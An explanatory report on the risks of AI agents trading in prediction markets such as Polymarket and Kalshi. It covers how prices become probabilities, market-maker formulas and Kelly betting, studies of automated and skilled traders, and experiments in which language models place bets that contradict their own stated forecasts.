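# Risks of AI agents trading in forecasting and prediction markets

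## How a prediction market turns bets into a probability

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens. The price moves between zero and one dollar as they buy and sell, and most readers take it as the probability of the event. These markets have a respectable forecasting record. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) cites a count in which the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange for bets on US presidential elections, beat major opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons.

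Prediction markets stayed small for a long time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), US exchanges listed an average of five new contracts of this kind a year between 2006 and 2020, then 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025. The two best-known platforms, Polymarket and Kalshi, now handle billions of dollars of bets a month. Most of that is ordinary gambling; sport makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026).

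Some traders are now AI agents, programs in which a language model makes the forecast, chooses the trade, or both. Robinhood, a large US retail broker, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts to automate trading (Galanis, 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*). The accuracy of a market's price depends on the bets behind it, so it matters whether an agent's bets follow from its forecasts and whether many agents make the same mistakes.

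### What a 60-cent price means

Suppose a "Yes" contract pays $1 if a bill passes by June and trades at 60 cents. A trader who thinks the bill has a 70% chance of passing expects the contract to pay 70 cents on average, for a gain of 10 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 50% would instead buy a "No" contract, which costs 40 cents, pays $1 if the bill doesn't pass, and is worth 50 cents by that trader's estimate. Buying "Yes" raises the price of "Yes" and buying "No" lowers it, until the two sides balance. The price then lies somewhere among the traders' beliefs, which is the only basis for reading 60 cents as a 60% probability.

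*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2006) shows that the price may be a poor guide to traders' average belief. In its model, each trader has a fixed budget, takes the price as given and cares only about expected winnings. Traders therefore put their entire budget on Yes if their belief is above the price, and on No if it is below. Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so at a price of 60 cents, 60 cents must be staked on Yes for every 40 staked on No. That price therefore shows only that 60% of the money belongs to traders who think the chance is above 60%. If they think it is only just above, and everyone else is certain the bill will fail, the average belief is close to 0.36. If they are certain it will pass, and everyone else thinks the chance is just under 60%, the average is close to 0.84. Manski shows that for any price p, the average belief lies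 between p² and 2p − p². This range is widest at 50 cents and narrows towards either extreme, so at 95 cents the average must be between about 0.90 and 1.00.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that few people bet like that. If traders instead have logarithmic utility, meaning an extra dollar matters less to them the richer they are, the price exactly equals the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs. For other degrees of caution, they simulated markets in which beliefs spanned ten percentage points, and the price typically came within one point of the average. The gap grew when beliefs were more spread out and when the price was near $0 or $1. They also compared market prices for American football games with the probabilities stated by an average of 1,320 people per game in a free contest. The prices tracked the average stated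 belief closely but were somewhat more extreme.

For markets made up of people, Wolfers and Zitzewitz's argument is stronger than Manski's. They call his example a worst case, and the football data do not fit it. But their argument depends on human caution. Programs that each staked their full allowance on any small edge would fit Manski's model much more closely.

Time and risk require a smaller correction. Buyers' money is tied up until the contract settles, so they pay a little less than the probability. For company-earnings contracts that last about ten days, *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calculates that an investor who believes the chance is 60% would pay 59.9 cents at a 4% annual discount rate and 59.7 cents at 20%. If the contract had a year to run, the same investor would pay about 58 cents at the 4% rate.

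### Order books and automated market makers

Polymarket and Kalshi both match traders through an order book, a list of open offers to buy and sell. On Polymarket, a new market has no price until two offers match. If one person bids 60 cents for Yes and another bids 40 cents for No, the bids add up to a dollar, and the platform turns that dollar into a Yes contract for the first person and a No contract for the second. The site then displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer to sell (the "ask"). With a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40, visitors see 37%, though nobody can immediately trade at that price. If the gap is wider than ten cents, the site shows the last trade price instead.

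The book also shows how many contracts are wanted or offered at each price, which determines price impact, or how far a trade of a given size moves the price. Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, a help page for users, gives an example with buyers waiting for 75,000 Yes contracts at 71 cents and only 5,010 contracts on offer at 74 cents. A trader could buy every contract offered at 74 cents for about $3,700, and the next buyer would have to pay a higher price. A seller would need to sell more than $53,000 worth of contracts to fill all the bids at 71 cents.

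Order books work badly when there are few traders. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2012) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which traders stay away because other traders are scarce, and anyone who posts an offer reveals information with little chance of a trade. The usual remedy is a market maker, a person or formula that always offers to buy and sell. Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) is the standard formula, and readers need to know it to follow most laboratory work on prediction markets with AI agents.

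The LMSR keeps a count q_i of the contracts outstanding on each outcome i. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, write its cost function, with natural logarithms, as

C(q) = b log( Σ exp(q_i / b) )

A trader who changes the counts pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of outcome i at any moment is

p_i = exp(q_i / b) / Σ exp(q_j / b)

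so the prices of all outcomes always add up to one.

Suppose a market has two outcomes, b is 100, and no contracts have been sold. Both prices are 0.50 and C is 100 × log 2, or $69.31. A trader buys 20 Yes contracts. C rises to $79.81, the trader pays the difference of $10.50, and the Yes price moves to 0.55. The average cost is 52.5 cents a contract because the price climbed during the purchase.

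The constant b sets how deep the market is. With b = 1,000, the same 20 contracts would move the price only to 0.505, and with b = 10, to 0.88. A deeper market can cost its sponsor more, because the sponsor covers the formula's losses. With n outcomes at equal starting prices, those losses cannot exceed b log n, which is $69.31 for two outcomes and b = 100. Chen and Pennock treat the losses as the cost of gathering the information.

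### The bet that a forecast implies

Let q now stand for a trader's own probability and p for the price of Yes. Any trader who wants more money and has no stake in the event outside the market should buy Yes if q is above p and No if q is below p. How much it should buy depends on its goal.

A trader with linear utility values every dollar equally and maximises its expected winnings. On an order book where its own trades hardly move the price, it bets as much as it is allowed to. If it has $100 and believes an event has a 60% chance of happening, and contracts cost $0.50, it buys 200 contracts and ends with $200 or nothing. Its expected wealth is $120, but if it bets everything this way ten times in a row, its chance of having any money left is about 0.6%.

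The LMSR limits how much the same trader buys, because each contract costs more than the last. In the market with b = 100, the trader buys about 40.5 contracts for $22.31. It stops when the price reaches 0.60, which matches its belief, since any further contract would cost more than it thinks the contract is worth. Chen and colleagues note that this is the best strategy for a risk-neutral trader who considers only the current trade.

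A trader with logarithmic utility maximises the long-run growth of its money. Wolfers and Zitzewitz derive how many contracts it buys, and multiplying by the price gives the share of wealth it stakes:

(q − p) / (1 − p)

If a trader believes the probability of Yes is q and the price p is lower, the Kelly bet is to spend (q − p) / (1 − p) of their money on Yes. For a belief of 0.6 and a price of 0.5, that share is 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%. A trader with $100 spends $20 on 40 contracts and ends with $120 if the outcome is Yes or $80 if it is No. When q is below p, the trader bets on No instead, and the share is (p − q) / p.

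More cautious traders bet less. With the degree of risk aversion that Wolfers and Zitzewitz found to fit the football data best, the stake in this example would be about 4%. So an observer cannot call a bet of 4%, 20% or everything a mistake without knowing the agent's goal. From here on, a belief-action mismatch means a bet that differs in side or size from what the agent's stated forecast and stated goal together imply. The stated forecast is the probability the model gives when asked.

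### Measuring whether prices are accurate

A single outcome cannot show whether a 60% forecast was right, so every measure of accuracy pools many contracts. A market is well calibrated if its prices match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the contracts that trade at 70 cents should pay out. In the earnings markets that Gómez-Cram and colleagues collected from Polymarket, the average price one day before the announcement was 71 cents, and 74% of the companies beat the analysts' estimate. Those figures are close, though a full test would compare prices with outcomes within each price range. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell one company from another, for example by quoting 74% for every company in this sample.

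The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts as the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, averaged over all questions. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25.

Log error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If an event happens, the log error is 0.51 for a forecast of 0.6 and 4.6 for a forecast of 0.01. It grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero, whereas the Brier score for a single question never exceeds 1. The choice between the two measures can change a conclusion. Galanis, who scores markets by log error, finds that the worst fifth of markets account for most of the average error.

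Both measures come from proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real belief. The football contest used one that awarded 100 − 400 × (outcome − forecast)² points per game. A player who believes a team has a 60% chance of winning expects 4 points from reporting 60% and −60 from reporting 100%. Scoring by plain distance from the outcome is not proper, because the same player would do best by reporting 100%. Prizes can undermine even a proper rule. Only the top three players won cash, so a player might prefer a long shot at first place to a solid score. About 40% of players reported 0% or 100% for at least a tenth of their games, but they made up only 5% of those who finished in the top 5%.

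The logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) is a proper scoring rule that pays each trader according to how much their trade improves the market's forecast. If the event happens, a trader who moved its price from p to r earns b × (log r − log p), which is the reduction in log error multiplied by b, the market's liquidity parameter.

### From question to order

An AI agent starts from the text of a question and the rules for settling it. It collects evidence, usually by searching the web, and its language model estimates a probability. In some designs, ordinary code then compares that probability with the market price, picks a side, decides how much to stake and sends the order to the platform. In others, the model also chooses the trade, and its choice may be inconsistent with the probability it gave.

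An agent can go wrong by forecasting a slightly different event from the one in the contract. Polymarket's earnings contracts use the analysts' estimate from the day the market opens as the threshold. For NVIDIA's report in November 2025, the threshold was $1.25 a share, on one accounting basis. An agent that used a later estimate or a different accounting basis could make a good forecast of the wrong event.

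An agent can pick the wrong side if it bets on the outcome it expects and ignores the price. If it thinks an event is 70% likely and Yes trades at 80 cents, it should expect to lose ten cents on each Yes contract it buys, even though the event is probable.

Errors in bet size are harder to notice because the agent is still betting on the right side. If an agent is told to maximise the long-run growth of its money, and it forecasts 0.6 when the price is 0.5, it should stake 20% of its money. If it stakes 80% each time, its wealth will shrink by about a quarter per bet over a long run, even though each bet has a positive expected return.

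The last step is to execute the trade. On the Polymarket book with a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40, an agent with a forecast of 38% sees a displayed price of 37% and may conclude that Yes is underpriced. But buying immediately costs 40 cents, for an average loss of two cents, so the right action is to wait or do nothing. A limit order left on the book may fill only partly, or fill after news has made the trade unfavorable. Galanis ran experiments on an LMSR partly to remove these problems, and gave each agent a calculation of how far candidate trades would move the price, to help it turn a belief into a trade.

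### Who reads the price

Most people who see these prices never trade. CBS began using Kalshi's data in its election coverage in the autumn of 2026, with Kalshi as a sponsor. *CBS Touts Integration of Kalshi, Their “Prediction Market Sponsor,” Into Election Coverage* (Zhang, 2026) describes CBS as the latest of many outlets to partner with the company. According to Asterisk, the markets on the 2026 Iran war were useful to energy traders and shipping companies, and many professionals see the odds in the news without ever opening Polymarket. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these exchanges in the US, argues that even contracts on a sports team could help nearby hotels and restaurants plan. Officials and company managers learn from market prices more generally, so a less informative price can lead to worse decisions.

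Demand for market forecasts is uneven. The Asterisk essay, whose author runs a company that sells AI forecasts, finds little sign that anyone acts on the markets in health or climate. Kalshi's early markets on COVID-19 averaged $8,000 in volume. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would reach a level they then exceeded. An error in that market may have done little harm, but an error in a heavily quoted election or war market reaches more people.

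Forecasting tools can also use market prices, and copying the price is an effective strategy, though a tool that does this copies the market's mistakes along with its information. In the 2003 football contest, two mock entrants that only submitted market prices as forecasts finished seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000.

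## Who trades and who sets the price

Accounts run by programs place most of the trades on Polymarket, but a much larger group of skilled accounts, about 3% of the total, seems to be mostly responsible for making its prices accurate. It is unclear from the trading records how much the two groups overlap, and even less clear how many of the programs are AI agents.

### How much of the trading is automated

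Polymarket settles its bets on a public blockchain, so anyone can see every trade and the wallet (blockchain account) that made it. The largest count of automated trading, Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), covers 1.65 billion trades by 2.35 million wallets between September 2025 and August 2026.

Bitquery first looked up each wallet in Polymarket's public directory of accounts. A wallet without a profile has probably never used the website and traded through the API instead. About 15% of wallets had no profile, but they accounted for only 4% of the money, and most of the busiest automated wallets had ordinary accounts with usernames. A timing test was more useful. It counted a wallet as automated if, in any month, the wallet placed orders in every hour of at least one day and its orders were typically less than a minute apart.

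The timing test was passed by 12,685 wallets, or 0.5%. They placed 63% of all trades but accounted for only 28% of the money traded, so their average trade was less than a quarter the size of everyone else's. These shares include all of a wallet's trades if it passed the test in any month. Counting only trades from the months in which a wallet passed lowers the shares to 57% of trades and 24% of the money.

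Automated wallets' share of the money traded is highest just before a contract settles. It is 55% in the last 15 minutes, 26% between an hour and a day before settlement, and 16% when settlement is more than a week away. The odds that newspapers quote for an election months away therefore come from a market where most of the money is traded by people or slower programs. But the automated share of all money traded rose from about 16% in September 2025 to 31% in August 2026. That month, 49% of the money was in trades with an automated wallet on at least one side.

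The timing test misses any program that pauses or acts slowly, and it doesn't show who owns a wallet or how its program makes decisions. One owner can also run several wallets and trade between them. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) found that, across 600 Polymarket markets, wallets trading with themselves made up 1% of trading in the median market and 22% in the worst. Bitquery sells blockchain data and advertises its tools alongside the results, so it gains from a striking number. But it publishes its rules, and anyone can check them against the public record.

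Most Polymarket users trade far less than these programs. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed 11,989 accounts for six weeks from May 2026. The median account made 46 trades, and the typical net loss was under $2. Among the 11% of accounts that made at least 1,000 trades, the typical loss was about $140. Pew drew its sample from accounts that had recently traded in ten busy markets, so the sample probably overstates how active the average user is. Even so, the larger losses among heavy traders are a reason not to treat heavy trading as a sign of skill.

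### Heavy traders on Kalshi

Kalshi does not publish records of individual users, but it gave some to Crane and Strumpf. For *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), they analysed anonymised trades in Kalshi's election contracts from 4 October to 5 November 2024. They grouped traders by number of trades and calculated each group's profit after fees as a share of the dollars it traded.

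| Trades made | Share of users | Share of volume | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

Some users made more than 5,000 trades in 33 days, or over 150 a day. Crane and Strumpf think these users either watch the market continuously or trade by algorithm, but the records do not show which.

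The marginal-trader hypothesis holds that a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price, even if most participants are biased. One test of it compared traders' bets with the politics of their home areas. Among people with ten trades or fewer, those from more Republican areas put more of their money on Republicans. Home-area politics had no relation to the bets of traders with more than 100 trades, who supplied 93% of the volume.

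Kalshi's prices were also more accurate than three forecasting models based on polls. Over the last month of the presidential race, Kalshi's average Brier score was 0.185, against 0.241 to 0.252 for the models (lower is better). PredictIt, an exchange that limits each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219, which fits the idea that accuracy depends on letting well-informed traders bet heavily. But this is a single election, and the ranking would have reversed if Trump had lost, because the markets gave him a 57% to 60% chance of winning and the models gave him about 50%.

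In nineteen Senate races, Kalshi scored 0.090, slightly better than the 0.094 of FiveThirtyEight, one of the poll-based models. In 24 House districts, FiveThirtyEight did clearly better, scoring 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241. Those House contracts opened six days before the election and attracted only $236,000 in total. Crane and Strumpf suggest that good traders had little reason to take part with so little money in the market, though they accept that the sample is too small to rule out chance.

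It is also hard to credit Kalshi's heavy traders with its accuracy, because Kalshi's presidential price closely followed Polymarket's, and Polymarket scored better, at 0.166. A program that bought on Kalshi whenever the price there fell below Polymarket's would have made Kalshi more accurate and probably earned a profit, without adding any information of its own.

### The informed minority on Polymarket

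The most direct attempt to find out whose trades carry information is *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?*, a 2026 working paper by Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Jensen and Howard Kung. It uses every Polymarket trade from 2023 to 2025, covering 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion. With so many accounts, thousands will make large profits by luck, so it is hard to tell from profits alone which traders are informed.

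*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes in detail a sign-randomisation test for identifying skilled accounts. The test keeps each account's events, prices, bet sizes and timing but chooses at random whether the account bought or sold. All the trades within one event flip together, because bets on the same event tend to win or lose together. The test repeats this 10,000 times, and an account counts as skilled if fewer than 5% of the random versions make at least as much profit as the account really did.

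Suppose an account bets $100 on each of ten events at a price of 50 cents, so that every bet wins or loses $100. If it wins nine, it makes $800. Random choices would do at least as well about 1.1% of the time, so the account counts as skilled. If it wins eight, random choices would do at least as well about 5.5% of the time, and the account counts as lucky.

The test labels 3.14% of accounts as skilled winners and 29% as lucky winners. Nearly all other accounts lost money. The skilled accounts and a small group of market makers took just over 30% of all gains, and the lucky winners took the rest. Large profits were a poor guide to skill, since only 12% of the top earners were in the skilled group, according to crypto.news.

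The 3% figure is weak evidence of skill by itself, because a 5% threshold would let through up to 5% of accounts even if everyone bet at random. The researchers found better evidence by classifying accounts on one set of events and testing them on another. Of the accounts classified as skilled on the first set, 44% qualified again on the second, whereas luck alone would produce about 5%. In published studies of mutual funds, only about 10% of skilled managers keep that status. The researchers chose the second set at random, not from a later period, so the result shows consistency across events but not that an account's skill lasts for years.

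Skilled accounts' orders also predicted the next price movement and the final outcome. Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, adds that these accounts react to news as soon as it arrives. The majority of accounts produce most of the volume but do not make prices more accurate, and their losses go to the skilled minority.

If this is right, the number of AI agents in a market matters less than whether any of them belong to the informed minority. The test can't be used to find out, because it does not separate software from people. Nechepurenko points out that it also does not show why an account is skilled. A basketball bettor who reads injury news quickly, a program that exploits price differences between exchanges and an official with secret information can all pass. The study pools sports, politics and cryptocurrency markets,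 where those advantages differ, so 3% may be a poor estimate for any one type of market.

A trader who bets on a single event can never pass the test, because choosing a side at random would match a winning bet half the time. Three accounts bet heavily on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before a US military operation captured him in January 2026, and the test classifies all three as lucky. US prosecutors later charged a soldier involved in planning the operation with using classified information to make about $410,000 on Polymarket.

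To find insiders, the researchers looked for accounts that opened within a week before an event, bet only on that event, made at least $1,000 and then stopped. They found 1,950. These accounts' bets predicted outcomes well, but partly because an account had to make money to be on the list. Their trading volume did not significantly reduce pricing errors. Insiders may explain sudden moves in a few markets, but they do not seem to explain Polymarket's general accuracy.

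### Profits without better forecasts

A trader can also make money without knowing more than anyone else. Joshua Della Vedova, a researcher at the University of San Diego, studied 222 million trades. According to the abstract in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it no more often than a coin flip would but earned $133 million.

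The price they paid explains this. Someone who pays 55 cents for contracts that win 51.3% of the time loses an average of 3.7 cents on each, while a program that pays 48 cents for contracts that win half the time gains an average of two cents. The program can get that price by leaving an offer on the order book and waiting for an impatient trader to accept it. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found the same pattern in 588 million Polymarket trades. Successful traders posted limit orders, while unsuccessful ones bought and sold at whatever price was available. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits.

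This kind of trading can still make prices more accurate. Dubach notes that prices reflect less of what people know when trading is expensive, and programs that compete to offer better prices make trading cheaper for informed traders. The business also does not seem to be concentrated in one or two firms, since Dubach estimates that the median market in the sample had the equivalent of about 32 equally active wallets posting offers.

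It is less clear that automated traders make money as a group. Bitquery added up the results for contracts that both opened and settled between 11 and 19 August 2026.

| Wallets | Number | Result before fees | Fees paid | Result after fees | Finished ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 3,362 | −$472,989 | $2,349,133 | −$2,822,122 | 34.4% |
| All others | 84,417 | +$772,098 | $4,627,819 | −$3,855,721 | 37.8% |

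After fees, the average automated wallet lost about $840 and the average other wallet about $46. Bitquery's figures before fees are too imprecise to show which group did better. One trader's gain is another's loss, so the two groups' totals should cancel out, but they are off by $299,109, more than half the loss Bitquery reports for automated wallets before fees.

Bloomberg News reached a different result when it analysed every wallet active since the beginning of 2025. *The House Always Wins*, MyToken's repost of the analysis, reports that a small number of apparent bots took most of the winners' profits and everyone else lost $131 million in total. A version in The Edge Singapore adds that most bots lost money, but bots as a group made money because the winners gained so much. Bloomberg's analysis is the better guide to overall profits because it covers a longer period. Bitquery's data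 is more recent but covers only nine days of short-lived contracts. Both analyses suggest that someone who starts running a trading bot should expect to lose money.

### How many of the programs are AI agents

Most of the automated trading that these studies describe does not need a language model. *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that it relies mainly on speed and arbitrage (profiting from inconsistent prices). One wallet, 0x8dxd, reportedly turned about $300 into more than $400,000 in a month by buying 15-minute cryptocurrency contracts whenever Polymarket's odds lagged behind prices on cryptocurrency exchanges. The same username appears in Bitquery's count of the ten automated wallets that paid the most fees, with 4.8 million trades.

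Wallets that typically wait less than a second between orders place 28% of all Polymarket trades. A language model could have written their code, but the model is unlikely to read the news and make a new forecast before each order. If an AI agent did work that way and bet a few times a day, Bitquery's timing test would classify it as an ordinary user. The true figure for AI agents could therefore be higher or lower than 0.5%.

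A much higher figure is widely repeated. In March 2026 the news site CoinDesk reported that AI agents were in use on more than 30% of Polymarket wallets, and credited the figure to an analytics platform called LayerHub. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted the article. A blog post by New York City Servers, a hosting company, gave the figure as "over 30% of wallet activity", which is a different quantity because a few accounts can produce a large share of activity, as Bitquery's count shows.

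Neither version is good evidence about AI agents. Thirty per cent of the wallets in Bitquery's data would be about 700,000, or 55 times as many as passed its timing test. That test could miss many slow programs, but a blockchain records only what a wallet traded and when, so LayerHub would need some other way to tell that a language model chose the trades. CoinDesk's sentence does not mention one. The figure for activity is close to Bitquery's 31% of money in August, but Bitquery's figure covers all kinds of software. At most, the claim supports the view that automated trading is common.

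According to the same blog post, more than 37% of AI agents are in profit, compared with 7% to 13% of people. The figure for people looks far too low as a baseline, since 44% of accounts in Pew's sample made money over six weeks, as did 38% of the wallets that did not look automated in Bitquery's nine days. The agents' 37% is unremarkable next to either number. The share in profit also depends on the length of the period and whether the count includes fees, so a fair test would compare agents and people in the same markets over the same weeks.

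### How ordinary users get an agent

Until recently, someone who wanted a trading program had to write one or find one to run. In September 2026, Public, a US investing app, began offering automated trading on Kalshi. In *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, Grigera Naón (2026) reports that a user describes a strategy in ordinary language and Public's AI turns it into rules, such as buying a contract or selling a stock when the odds of an interest-rate cut reach a certain level. The user checks and approves the rules, which run as fixed code that cannot trade outside the chosen conditions.

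Public calls this an AI agent, but the language model mainly translates the user's request. If the user supplies the forecast and the conditions, the result is closer to older trading programs. The model could still misinterpret the request, and if the user approved the plan without noticing, the error would recur every time the conditions were met.

Agents that customers connect to Robinhood could instead make a fresh forecast before each trade, giving the language model much more influence over the trades. Start-ups are also entering the business. Elastics has raised $2 million to build agents for prediction markets under the name "Trade with Words", according to Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Becoming Algorithmic Trading Venues as AI Moves In*.

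Polystrat is an AI agent that trades on Polymarket around the clock for its owner. It runs on Olas, an agent platform that Valory develops. Valory's chief executive, David Minarsch, told CoinDesk that asking an off-the-shelf model about a market usually gives results "no better than a coin-flip", but that models in custom workflows have reached accuracy of 70% or more. Olas expects its agents to overtake human traders as the underlying models improve, according to Sandmark's *AI Agents Take The Reins Of Prediction Markets*.

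Minarsch's company builds those workflows. Their 70% accuracy does not show that they make money. An agent that always bought the favourite at a fair price of 70 cents would be right 70% of the time but only break even before fees.

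## Bets that do not follow from the agent's own forecast

An AI agent can forecast well and still trade badly, because a language model does not always use its own forecast when it picks a bet. In the most direct experiment, the GPT models bet against their forecasts more often than with them. More capable models released since then come much closer to acting on the probabilities they state, but they were tested on single choices, not in a live market.

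### How to measure what a model believes

Researchers need to measure a model's belief before they can tell whether a bet contradicts it. The easiest way is to ask the model for a forecast, but its answer is only generated text and may not affect its later choices.

Another measure of a model's belief uses the probabilities it gives to each candidate for the next word. Suppose a researcher asks whether a bill will pass and allows only the answers T and F. If the model gives T a probability of 0.6 and F a probability of 0.2, its belief that the bill will pass is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Papers call this a logit measure, after the raw scores used to compute the probabilities. With this measure, the model can't reason in writing before it answers. Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer.

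These measures of a model's confidence can differ widely. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared their calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Across several experiments, the error averaged 43 percentage points for the logit measure, 13 for stated probabilities and 12 for repeated questions.

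A model does not necessarily act on a well-calibrated measure of its confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answer a question, rate their confidence, and then choose whether to give the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The ratings follow that choice more closely than they follow whether the answer is correct. An agent's stated probability could therefore be a decent guide to its actions but a poor forecast of events.

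One can also infer the belief from choices alone. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a test, based on a theorem by the economists Echenique and Saito, of whether a model's choices at different prices fit any single belief combined with a single utility function that does not favour risk. Suppose a model, given the same evidence each time, buys Yes when Yes costs 60 cents and buys No when Yes costs 40 cents. The first choice requires a belief above 60% and the second requires one below 40%, so no single belief fits both. The test detects this by multiplying price ratios, whose product cannot exceed 1 if the choices are consistent. Here the product is (0.60 / 0.40) × (0.60 / 0.40) = 2.25.

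This test needs neither a stated forecast nor a known outcome, but it would be hard to use in a real market because prices carry information. A trader who sees Yes fall from 60 to 40 cents may have good reason to revise their forecast, and the test would count that as an inconsistency. It suits made-up markets in which the model is told that prices carry no information.

### The Metaculus experiment

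Pal and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and three smaller open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts events. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended.

For each question, the researchers recorded the model's belief as a stated probability and with the logit measure. They then showed the model a market price, gave it $100 and asked it to place a bet that would maximise either linear or logarithmic utility. The "price" was a crowd forecast from Metaculus, where users submit probabilities and do not trade.

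The models also had to bet on a fair coin, to check that they could do the arithmetic. With heads priced at 25 cents, a trader who believes the coin is fair should stake the full $100 on heads under linear utility and $33.33 under logarithmic utility. GPT-4o and both Gemini models got all four versions right. GPT-4o mini, Mistral and Llama always picked the right side but sometimes the wrong amount. Gemma picked the wrong side in two versions.

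One of the two worked examples of the Kelly bet in the coin-toss prompt is wrong. For a belief of 0.15 and a price of 0.25, it recommends betting $13.30 on No, but the formula gives (0.25 − 0.15) / 0.25 of the bankroll, or $40. The stronger models evidently did well despite the error.

On the Metaculus questions, the same models did far worse. The researchers compared the side of each bet with the side that the model's recorded belief implied. The two sides matched at most 79% of the time for any combination of model, goal and belief measure, and for the GPT models they often matched less than half the time. The bets were not random, though, because each model's choice of side under linear utility had a correlation of about 90% with its choice under logarithmic utility.

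Pal and colleagues also measured how far, in dollars, each bet was from the one the model's belief implied. A $100 bet on Yes is $200 away from a $100 bet on No. For comparison, they calculated the same distance for a trader who never bets and for one who gives every event a 50% chance. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the implied bets than either trader's, however the researchers measured belief.

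A bet is farther from the Kelly formula's recommendation than no bet if it is on the wrong side or more than twice the recommended size, so these distances alone cannot show which error the models made. For example, if the formula recommends $10 on Yes, a trader who stays out is $10 away, while a model that bets $25 on Yes is $15 away even though it chose the right side. The comparison of sides is better evidence that the models' bets contradicted their forecasts.

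### Whether the price could explain the reversed bets

The researchers recorded each forecast before the model saw the market price. A sensible forecaster usually moves towards the crowd after learning that it disagrees, so some gap between the early forecast and the bet is not a mistake.

Suppose a model starts with a belief q, sees a price p, and gives its own view a weight w between 0 and 1. Its new belief is wq + (1 − w)p, and the gap between that belief and the price is

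w(q − p)

which is smaller than before but has the same sign. With a forecast of 0.7, a price of 0.5 and equal weights, the new belief is 0.6, and the Kelly stake falls from 40% to 20%. The model should still buy Yes, and under linear utility it should still stake everything. Deferring to the price can explain smaller bets under logarithmic utility, but it cannot explain bets on the other side.

A model that deferred completely would have no reason to bet, but the prompt required a "concrete bet", so it might pick a side arbitrarily and be wrong about half the time. Random changes in a model's estimate between the forecast and the bet would also push the error rate towards half, especially when the forecast was close to the price. A model would be wrong in a clear majority of cases only if it had a consistent reason to pick the other side, and the 90% correlation suggests that there was one.

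The cause may have been a habit of betting on the more likely outcome at any price, such as buying Yes at 80 cents when the forecast is 70%. If a model's forecasts are usually less extreme than the crowd's, this habit alone could put most of its bets on the wrong side. The coin toss could not reveal this habit because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

The same bet can also be rational. Suppose the event had even odds before anyone looked into it, and the model and the crowd then found independent evidence. A forecast of 70% corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, and a price of 80 cents to odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying them gives odds of about 9.3 to 1, or a probability of about 90%. A model that combined the evidence this way would be right to buy Yes at 80 cents, even though its own earlier forecast implied buying No. This probably explains few of the bets, since Metaculus users can read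 most of what a model learned in training and much that came later.

The wording of the prompt may matter more. Pal and colleagues described the market as "inefficient" in the prompt, showed the model the price, and then asked for a new probability estimate. In their only worked example, the trader's belief is ten points above the price and the correct bet is on Yes. A model that imitated this example would favour Yes on every question, under both goals. Repeating the experiment with a No example would show how much of the mismatch comes from the choice of example.

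Comparing each bet with the new estimate instead of the old one would also help. Suppose a model forecasts 70%, then sees a price of 80 cents and buys Yes. If it raised its estimate to 85% before buying, the bet was correct given the new forecast. If its estimate is still 70%, the bet contradicts its forecast. The published comparison treats both cases as the same error.

Pal and colleagues accept that the mismatch between bets and forecasts may be partly due to how they measured belief. The logit measure is easy to blame because it was poorly calibrated, but the models also bet against their stated probabilities, which were much better calibrated. The researchers think it equally plausible that a model has no fixed confidence that it uses for every decision.

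Their other experiments fit that view. In one, a user told the model its answer was wrong, and the researchers checked whether it held more firmly to answers it was more confident in. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and GPT-4o mini 0.88, against 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two GPT models often bet on the wrong side, yet they were the most consistent of the seven models in this test. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that acts on its confidence in conversation will also do so in a market.

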